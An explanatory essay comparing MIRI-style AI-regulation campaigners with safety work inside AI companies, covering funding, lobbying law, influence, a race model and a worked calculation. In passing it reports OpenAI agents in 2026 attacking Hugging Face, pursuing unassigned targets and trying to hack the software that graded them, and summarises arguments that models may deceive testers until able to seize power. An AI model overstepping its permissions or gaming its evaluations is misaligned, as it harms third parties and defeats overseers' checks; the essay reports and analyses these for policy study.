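# Advocating AI regulation without building AI: the strategy of MIRI and similar groups, and how their influence compares with safety work inside AI companies

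## The groups that advocate without building AI, and the safety teams inside AI companies

Some people fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. Some of them work for organisations that don't build it and press governments to regulate or stop it. Others work at companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and try to make the systems safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the best known of the groups that don't build AI. Its staff want an internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

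They fear superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. The field's central technical problem is alignment, which means getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI worked on that problem for most of its history before it turned to politics.

### How MIRI came to campaign

MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a strategy update by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (MIRI, 2024), the founders assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this was completely wrong, and from around 2003 the institute worked on what came to be called alignment a decade later.

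According to its published timeline, MIRI spent 2006 to 2012 mostly on building a community through Yudkowsky's essays, the blog LessWrong that grew out of them, and an annual conference. After changing its name in 2013, it concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and in 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this newer programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years regrouping. In Bourgon's update, MIRI extends this judgment to the whole field, most of which it thought was working on questions other than the core difficulty.

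GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of MIRI's researchers more than they had expected, which suggested that less time remained for a technical solution. Meanwhile, the public and politicians were more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME that called an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs (the computations that produce new models) the minimum necessary. The article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

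MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Its first priority became policy, specifically an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientific understanding has changed drastically and governments can keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. Its second priority was communications in support of that policy, and its third was research. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, adding that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

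One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's real advantage. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at the AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. That period ends in January 2027, so events from 2024 to 2026 are a fair test of her forecast.

The resulting institution is small. MIRI (2025) reported in a fundraising appeal that its communications team had about seven full-time staff at the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. The other main unit, the Technical Governance Team, dates from 2024. Its researchers study questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs, and they have drafted an international agreement for a halt. They also answer government consultations, and in 2024 and 2025 they joined the working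 groups on the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, an ordinary regulation that falls far short of a halt. Bourgon has testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI still does a small amount of alignment research.

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and budgeted roughly $8 million for 2026: $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (which includes most of the governance work) and $2.6 million for operations. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, but MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) disclosed $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

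MIRI's 2026 output shows its focus on public communication and governance research. *Announcing*, its newsletter from that summer, introduced a daily news and commentary service and listed an opinion article in The Hill, a series of debates and interviews, and six governance papers for a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The news service covers extinction alongside everyday subjects such as jobs and privacy, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for the everyday subjects will go on to read its argument about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares had already made that argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

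Others in the field have made a similar shift. Jeffrey Ladish launched the nonprofit Palisade Research to study AI risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he concluded a couple of years later that the field now had plenty of research but lacked people to explain it to the public.

### What the other groups ask for

The non-building groups are easiest to sort by what they want from governments. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI all want governments to stop something, although each would stop a slightly different thing.

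ControlAI, which works in Britain and the United States, asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Its staff brief lawmakers and their aides one office at a time, and it says it also drafts bills, produces videos and runs advertising campaigns. PauseAI, a citizens' movement with national branches, wants a pause that covers the most powerful AI systems in general. The charter of PauseAI Global (2026) says the group does not want to end AI development permanently, only to pause it until binding international safety standards are in place. Bourgon's update says MIRI would also think it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. But while PauseAI Global would accept adequate standards and safeguards as grounds for resuming development, MIRI wants a drastic change in what scientists understand. MIRI's leaders doubt that regulators could easily tell when that change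 had happened.

PauseAI also works differently from the others, through volunteers. PauseAI UK volunteers helped organise a march past OpenAI's London offices in February 2026, and PauseAI US trains volunteers to lobby their own representatives. PauseAI has much less money than MIRI, and warned in a funding appeal that its money would run out in October 2026.

The Future of Life Institute belongs partly to this camp. In March 2023 it organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and in 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also employs policy specialists who work on the details of existing law, particularly the EU's AI Act.

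Three other groups mostly want to regulate AI development rather than halt it. The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence extinction statement, does research and gives other safety researchers access to a computing cluster. *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts* (Verma, 2023) covered the statement for The Washington Post. Encode began as a youth organisation and has co-sponsored AI safety bills in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for federal rules. Groups like these favour measures such as audits (outside checks on a model or on whether a company keeps its own promises), transparency (duties to publish safety plans and report incidents) and liability (making developers pay for harm their systems cause). A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still vote for any of these measures, but would find it hard to vote for a halt.

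The groups are divided by what they demand, which is a poor guide to what their members believe. Many people who lobby for audits think extinction is a real possibility, and MIRI's own researchers worked to improve a European code of practice.

### Safety work inside the companies

Lab-based safety work has three parts, and the people who do them can have quite different aims.

The safety teams' technical research is the part of their work closest to what MIRI once did. Researchers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest. In a field called interpretability, they study the numbers inside a model for signs of what it is computing. They also run evaluations, which test whether a model can, say, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they build systems that monitor models in use. Staff can do this work on models the company has not yet released,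 which outsiders can study only by invitation.

Companies use internal rules to decide how to act on the results. A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of the safeguards it will apply when its models reach given capabilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, each company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and commits to stronger security or a restricted release if the test comes out positive. A company can change its own framework unless a law prevents it.

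The third part is the company's own policy work: lobbying, testimony, public statements and political donations. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, a hostile opinion piece, puts federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Companies have to file these sums publicly, so the article's slant matters little here. Anthropic's total is almost exactly half of what MIRI expected to spend on everything in 2025. Not all of that money went on safety, since companies also lobby on chips, procurement and copyright. A company's lobbyists may even oppose a rule that its own safety researchers would welcome.

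Several organisations fall between the two strategies. METR and Apollo Research test frontier models without building any, but they depend on the companies for early access. Public First Action campaigns for AI regulation with financial backing from Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former congressman, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation. If Public First Action helps to pass a law, it would be wrong to credit either strategy alone, because its campaigners work outside the AI companies but some of its money comes from one.

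### What each legal form permits

American law distinguishes between types of political organisations. The labels 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) refer to paragraphs of the tax code, and a super PAC is a type of political committee that spends on elections.

| Legal form | Lobbying on bills | Backing or opposing candidates | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes, within a limit | No | Can deduct gifts from taxable income; names usually stay private |
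| 501(c)(4) group | Yes, without limit, if it serves the group's mission | Yes, but not as the main activity | No deduction; names usually stay private |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Yes, without limit, if it does not coordinate spending with the candidate | No deduction; names are public |

The limit on lobbying by charities still leaves them considerable room to advocate. Broadly, a message is lobbying only if it takes a view on specific legislation and goes either to legislators or to the public with a call to contact them. Telling a senator that superintelligence could kill everyone is education, while asking her to vote for a particular bill is lobbying. A charity can choose a spending test that lets it spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of mission spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. No more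 than a quarter of this allowance can go on appeals to the public. A charity with $7.1 million of mission spending, roughly MIRI's size in 2025, could therefore spend about $505,000 on lobbying, including about $126,000 on public appeals. The test counts only money, so unpaid volunteers' hours don't count toward the limit, which is an advantage for a charity like PauseAI US.

MIRI is a 501(c)(3), and Bourgon acknowledges in his update that this somewhat limits its policy work. It cooperates with groups that have more freedom. ControlAI, which in Britain is a company limited by guarantee (a common form for nonprofits), set up its American arm as a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. Neither a 501(c)(3) nor a 501(c)(4) can do as much in an election as a super PAC. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose supporters include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, fights AI regulation. Super PACs must disclose their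 donors, but when a 501(c)(4) gives money to one, the public sees the group's name and often not the names of its funders.

### Five stages of influence

A group can have an effect at any of five points: attention, when lawmakers or the public have heard the argument; stated support, when a named person has endorsed it; bill text, when a bill includes a proposal; enacted law; and finally changed conduct, when companies do something differently.

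Persuading legislators does not guarantee that they will act. Several members of Congress have told MIRI that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares influenced their thinking, but MIRI says it remains to be seen how much action will follow. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the threat from AI and told viewers there had been no serious discussion of it in Congress.

Turning a bill into law is harder still. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin explains how many votes a bill would need after the November 2026 elections. Ending a filibuster would take 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. He thinks the 60 votes are within reach but a veto override would be very hard. The kind of treaty MIRI wants would need the support of two-thirds of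 the senators present.

Even a law in force may not change what AI companies do. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days. But Hindustan Times notes that the law did not apply when OpenAI's agents went out of control in 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the agents were in an evaluation phase at the time. Safety staff inside AI companies can change their company's conduct directly, without legislation, though the company can also reverse the change.

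If something does change, whether a given group deserves credit depends on its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. For example, researchers cannot compare the United States Congress with an otherwise identical one that had no contact with MIRI.

Influence is also hard to attribute because several causes often act at once. MIRI credits the opening in 2023 to several events, including Yudkowsky's article, the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and MIRI immediately urged its supporters to ask politicians to back a halt. If a senator had come out for a pause the next week, the company, the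 campaigners and the latest news about AI could all have influenced the decision. Attribution is harder still because others might have done the same work. If MIRI had never drafted an agreement, another group might have, and when a safety researcher turns down a job at a company, someone else usually takes it.

Analysts have tried to work around the missing comparison. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's recruitment of British parliamentarians with eight other campaigns, from Greenpeace's Climate Vote to the People's Pledge, accounting for staffing and the advantages each had at launch. It judges further funding for ControlAI's outreach to be among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. This method can show whether ControlAI gathers supporters unusually fast, but not what those parliamentarians would have said without a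 briefing. Recruitment is also evidence only of stated support, which is three stages short of changed conduct.

Process tracing suits the later stages better. It involves reconstructing a decision from drafts, dates, letters and testimony to see who caused which change. If a clause was in the bill before the group proposed it, the group did not put it there. An amendment that repeats the wording of a group's letter, or a legislator's aide who recalls copying it, can come close to proving that the group caused the change.

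The method works equally well on claims about opponents. Hindustan Times claims that the AI laws of California and New York would have been bolder without opposition from "the likes of Leading the Future". But that super PAC launched in August 2025, about a month before Newsom signed the California law. Most of the bargaining over that bill had finished by then, so if industry pressure weakened it, the pressure came mainly from elsewhere.

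## The arguments for staying out and for taking part

MIRI and Anthropic both expect AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work, possibly soon, and both say that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is and about how the race to build such systems changes when a careful company joins it.

### The case for staying out

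People who refuse to build frontier AI usually rely on four premises:

1. Researchers will not solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence.
2. Only governments can stop the race to build it.
3. Joining an AI company speeds up the race and makes it look legitimate.
4. Outsiders can say candidly what they believe.

MIRI's *The Problem* is the fullest statement of the pessimism about alignment. Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than by writing goals into it, and nobody can yet look inside the trained system and see what its goals are. MIRI compares such a system to a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat him. The tiger has learned to connect certain actions with the whip, but it does not share the trainer's wish to stay alive.

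Engineers normally deal with such faults by trial and error, but MIRI thinks that will fail here. A system too weak to seize power may behave well because it has no better option. Tests on it therefore reveal little about a system strong enough to seize power, and the first serious failure of the stronger system could kill everyone. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

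Anthropic objects that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Its founding argument, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), describes scenarios ranging from optimistic ones, where existing techniques largely suffice, to pessimistic ones, where nobody can control a system much more capable than people. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific work can prevent it. Anthropic wants a research programme that is useful across the whole range.

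MIRI would answer that success with today's models does not show where in the range the world lies. Anthropic accepts much of this and warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. But the same reasoning counts against MIRI's confidence, because the failures of today's models cannot establish that the pessimistic scenario is true. The 90% figure is a judgement that MIRI has not derived from data.

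The premise about governments is less contentious than it looks, because a company that stops on its own leaves its competitors running. MIRI thinks even American rules copied by a few allies would fall short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), compares four futures and rates the dangers of each. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under an international halt, and high under either an American government project or continued light regulation. In the fourth future, countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and the paper rates the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high. These ratings are the researchers' own, and the low ones for a halt assume that countries comply. The paper names difficulty of implementation as one of a halt's drawbacks.

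Governments may refuse what MIRI asks for. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed slowing development, a much milder request than MIRI's. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei also thinks legislation is slow, and he urges companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

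In reply, Barnett and Scher propose starting with the off switch, because a government that doubts the extinction argument might still want the power to shut down AI projects that could help terrorists. The United States and China did agree that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents, though that falls far short of a halt. Amodei accepts that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. So neither side believes that the companies can end the race by themselves.

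Amodei's own writing also supports the charge that joining speeds up the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". According to *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, dozens of people at Anthropic work on making its models more capable although they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If Samin is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety draws people into the race who would otherwise stay out. As for legitimacy, MIRI says the industry's alignment work often seems to serve as a "fig leaf" against regulation.

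Defenders of joining argue that if everyone who worries about AI left the field, other people would take their jobs and progress would barely slow. But someone who discounts the harm they do because a replacement would do it must also discount the good for the same reason. The argument is also weakest for the people Samin describes, who would not be doing this work anywhere else. Anthropic has taken some precautions. It generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, and after training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, it waited to release Claude until the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

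### Why MIRI speaks bluntly

The last premise, candour, matters most to MIRI's daily work because it determines how its staff talk to politicians. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that lawmakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and it expects this process to turn any law meant to prevent extinction into an ineffective compromise. It thinks strong enough laws will pass only if legislators come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

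Advisers told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, which meant staying within the Overton window (the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme) and building credibility rather than losing it by seeming weird. MIRI considered this and declined for three reasons. Many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public, so nobody was making the candid case. Audiences are also tired of political manoeuvring and notice when someone is trying to manage them. Finally, MIRI is asking for drastic action, and it believes only the full message could motivate that.

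Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so someone who mentions extinction as though it were shameful invites people to treat it that way. He also wants people who work in AI policy to say what they believe.

MIRI accepts that its candour may lead people to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but it expects its reputation for straight talk to outlast that. Amodei takes the opposing view. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his complaint that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Such language could make serious listeners dismiss the whole subject, including moderate proposals. Researchers have studied whether radical demands help or hurt moderate groups in other movements. MIRI gives reasons to expect candour to work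 but no measurements, and says the effectiveness of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews is hard to measure.

Insiders also speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Amodei runs one of the companies that might cause a catastrophe, and he publishes long essays about that risk. But he cannot easily tell the public that his company should not exist.

### The complaint that the case is informal

MIRI's candour is useful only if its message is right, and some commenters on LessWrong doubted that it was. One objected that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field on the basis of analogies and metaphors. He put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%. His main complaint was that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could find out in time whether they were wrong. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected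 a small group to write a program that would then improve itself, had dismissed neural networks, and had played down the importance of computing power. Today's frontier systems are neural networks that companies train with enormous amounts of computing power.

Yudkowsky answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps toward them. One defender pointed out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. That comparison helps the critics at least as much, because a climate forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict its path. Another defender gave the better example of Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from watching birds that people would one day fly, long before anyone knew what a working aircraft would look like. Human brains are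 a similar reason to think superintelligence is possible, but no comparable example supports the claim in dispute, which is that it would kill everyone.

Amodei objects more specifically that the case for doom rests on a hidden assumption, that an advanced AI would obsessively pursue a single narrow goal. Readers debated this in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, where one commenter replied that it is a carefully argued conclusion. MIRI does argue for something close to it in *The Problem*, reasoning that a system must keep pushing toward an outcome despite obstacles to complete a long and difficult task, so companies that want such tasks done will build systems that behave this way.

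If this argument is right, then even before superintelligence, models should look more relentless and better at deceiving their testers as they improve at long tasks. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they went after targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the software that graded their performance, by Amodei's account. The incident fits MIRI's prediction and counts against the expectation that models would stay docile. But it doesn't settle whether MIRI or Amodei is right, because Amodei also worries about such behaviour and thinks researchers can learn to prevent it.

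Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a more general defence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They warn that lawmakers who wait for strong evidence will neglect any danger without a precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. But Casper and colleagues recommend regulation that produces evidence about AI risks. That is a good argument for the audits and disclosure rules that moderate groups want. A worldwide halt needs more support, because much more would be lost if the fear turned out to be mistaken.

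### The case for taking part

Those who join or found AI companies have four premises of their own:

1. Someone will build frontier AI whether or not careful people help.
2. Safety research needs frontier models.
3. A careful company at the front changes what rivals and regulators do.
4. Insiders get a hearing.

Amodei writes that a company that declines to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian governments. He also argues that the odds of AI development going well depend on how carefully developers train, test and restrict their models, so it matters who the developers are.

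MIRI replies that superintelligence built with present methods would kill its makers along with everyone else, whether they were a democracy or a dictatorship. The premise that someone will build frontier AI anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because the more often AI executives tell governments that nobody can stop the technology, the less likely governments are to try. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Yet by November 2026 he was proposing laws with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Someone may well build frontier AI anyway, but not necessarily as soon.

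The research premise is Anthropic's most distinctive one, and *Core views* gives several reasons for it. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which models argue against each other so that a person can judge the result. Researchers also need to see how well such methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models could prove it. Anthropic also says that paying to use a rival's model through its ordinary commercial interface is not enough, because interpretability research and some kinds of training require access to the model itself.

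Yet Anthropic has since shown that a researcher can get such access without working for the company. It has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders to whom it promised access like an employee's. Some company still has to own a frontier model and grant the access, but that is a stronger reason for one such company to exist than for any particular researcher to join it. Amodei's view of a pause in 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the founding argument. He thinks it would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, and compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, Anthropic's place at the frontier in 2023 was valuable mainly as preparation for later models, and the research it made possible at the time does little to justify any speed it added to the race.

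Amodei calls the premise about rivals the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques, and they have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. (The evidence on whether rivals did copy Anthropic needs separate treatment.)

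In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objects that the document never discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees will all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic runs two races, one for better safety practices and one for superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. Amodei answers that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. But he also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and thezvi points out that this weakens the case for being first.

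The last premise is that people inside an AI company can be heard by its leaders and by governments. One case at OpenAI counts against this. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, and ten months later it disbanded the team after mass resignations. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the team's leader, Jan Leike, said OpenAI had severely under-resourced it. Being heard by governments also raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

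Critics make the capture argument in two versions that predict opposite behaviour. In one, companies press for weak rules or for delay. Casper and colleagues cite a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, five of whose seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that it did not disclose. They compare the call for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In the other version, leading companies welcome strict rules that would shut out competitors. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) uses the economists' term rent-seeking for financial gains a firm makes through political influence at society's expense. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the public should let the industry police itself, and observes that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning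 it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A company's interest in a proposal does not make the proposal bad. Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside Anthropic too, and a warning can carry more weight from a company that stands to lose money by it than from a campaigner. Anthropic relies on this in *Core views*, which says that in a pessimistic scenario the company's job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous AI. But the people who would have to recognise that scenario are paid to build the product, so their judgement is open to suspicion, as is that of outside groups that accept company money, such as Public First Action.

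### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about competition as a small mathematical model. Carl Shulman contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

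Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which falls to zero once μ reaches *en*.

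If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*. The table gives the results for μ = 1.

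| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the danger. More teams usually raise it too, but they can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is higher when teams have information about capabilities than when they have none. That should trouble both camps, because companies can learn from published test results how close their rivals are. But secrecy makes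 agreements between teams harder to reach.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the claim that a race does not correct itself. A team that adds precautions on its own lowers its chance of winning, and at equilibrium it has no reason to add them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require a government, including building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

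The model also partly supports the fear that joining makes things worse, but mainly for founders. Adding a third company to a two-company race with full enmity and no information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, while an employee who joins an existing company leaves the number of teams unchanged. An employee can still change the gap between teams. When capabilities are public, strengthening the leader widens its lead and lets it be more cautious, and strengthening the runner-up has the opposite effect. The model therefore also partly supports the case for a careful company at the front, provided that the company is in fact ahead.

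Much of the argument between MIRI and Anthropic falls outside the model. Any team in the model can have total safety if it accepts a worse chance of winning, while MIRI's central claim is that no team can have total safety, whatever it gives up. The model also has no timeline, so it cannot show the harm of finishing earlier. Its teams respond to incentives but never copy each other's good practices, which leaves out the Race to the Top. Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *AI Arms Race*, suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that developers may need some safety for their AI to work well. If safety improves a product, careful teams lose less by it than the formula *c* − *s* implies.

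### A worked example of joining

Because the race model doesn't represent time, it can't show whether a particular group of people should join a particular company. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose fifty safety researchers are thinking of joining a company with a 30% chance of building superintelligence first. If it does, their work will cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. But their work also makes the company's models more useful, which brings superintelligence forward by one month, whoever builds it. Each month lost adds 0.3 points to the chance of catastrophe, because alignment researchers and governments have less time to prepare.

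Net benefit = (chance of being first × safety gained) − (months lost × cost of each month)

= (0.30 × 2) − (1 × 0.3) = 0.3 points

So the researchers should join. But if their work brings superintelligence forward by two months, the benefit disappears, and at three months joining raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. The size of this speedup differs greatly between jobs. Studying a model's internals may bring superintelligence forward by a few days, while developing a training method that also makes the model easier to sell could bring it forward by months. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running dispute of this kind over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Anthropic believes this work was safety research, but some people doubt it because the method also has commercial value.

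MIRI would put the safety gained near zero, so almost any loss of time would make joining a mistake. Amodei would put it higher, but he also believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment, which implies that each lost month matters a lot. In this example, joining becomes a mistake if each month is worth more than 0.6 points, or about 7 points a year. Anyone who shares Amodei's view of how much extra time matters therefore needs a large safety gain or a very small loss of time to justify joining.

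The effect of joining an AI company also depends on whom it would hire otherwise. Joining changes nothing if the company would hire equally good people anyway, but the case for joining is stronger if those people would do as much for its products and less for safety.

### Whether early warnings helped start the race

In the example, staying out has no effect on the speed of AI. MIRI's history gives reason to doubt that. In a 2023 Twitter post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. That December, The New York Times published an account of the industry's origins, listed in Gwern's *‘Anthropic’ directory*, with the headline claim that the people most afraid of AI had decided they should be the ones to build it. The headline does not mention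 MIRI.

Altman had some reason to provoke a man who wanted to shut his company down, and a short post is weak evidence about why a company exists. Altman's claim about DeepMind is easier to corroborate, since its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through MIRI's annual conference in 2010. Anthropic is a more mixed case. Amodei says he entered the field in 2014 because he had seen rapid progress and hoped AI would speed up medicine, and that he began working on its risks afterwards. Concern about those risks then shaped his reasons for founding Anthropic, so fear of AI did help to produce a leading AI company, though he doesn't say whether MIRI played any part.

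A warning that AI will be immensely powerful, and disastrous unless its makers take great care, could give an ambitious and careful person a reason to build it first.

No one knows how much the warnings sped up AI development. The discovery that models improve predictably with more data and computing power would have attracted companies and investors anyway. But if the warnings brought superintelligence forward by a year, at the example's invented rate they added 3.6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, twelve times the reduction the fifty researchers could hope to achieve.

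MIRI's message is harder to misread now, because MIRI says that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. The companies also already exist, so another warning is less likely to inspire someone to start one. But a government could still believe MIRI's claim that superintelligence would be powerful and ignore its warning about the danger. Trump's remark about winning shows that a president can hold that view, though nothing suggests that he got it from MIRI.

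## Meetings with lawmakers: what the campaigners' own records show

ControlAI's work is a partial test of the argument for candour. Since autumn 2024 its staff have told politicians directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and counted how many then publicly support the group. Most of the counts come from ControlAI itself.

### How ControlAI briefs politicians

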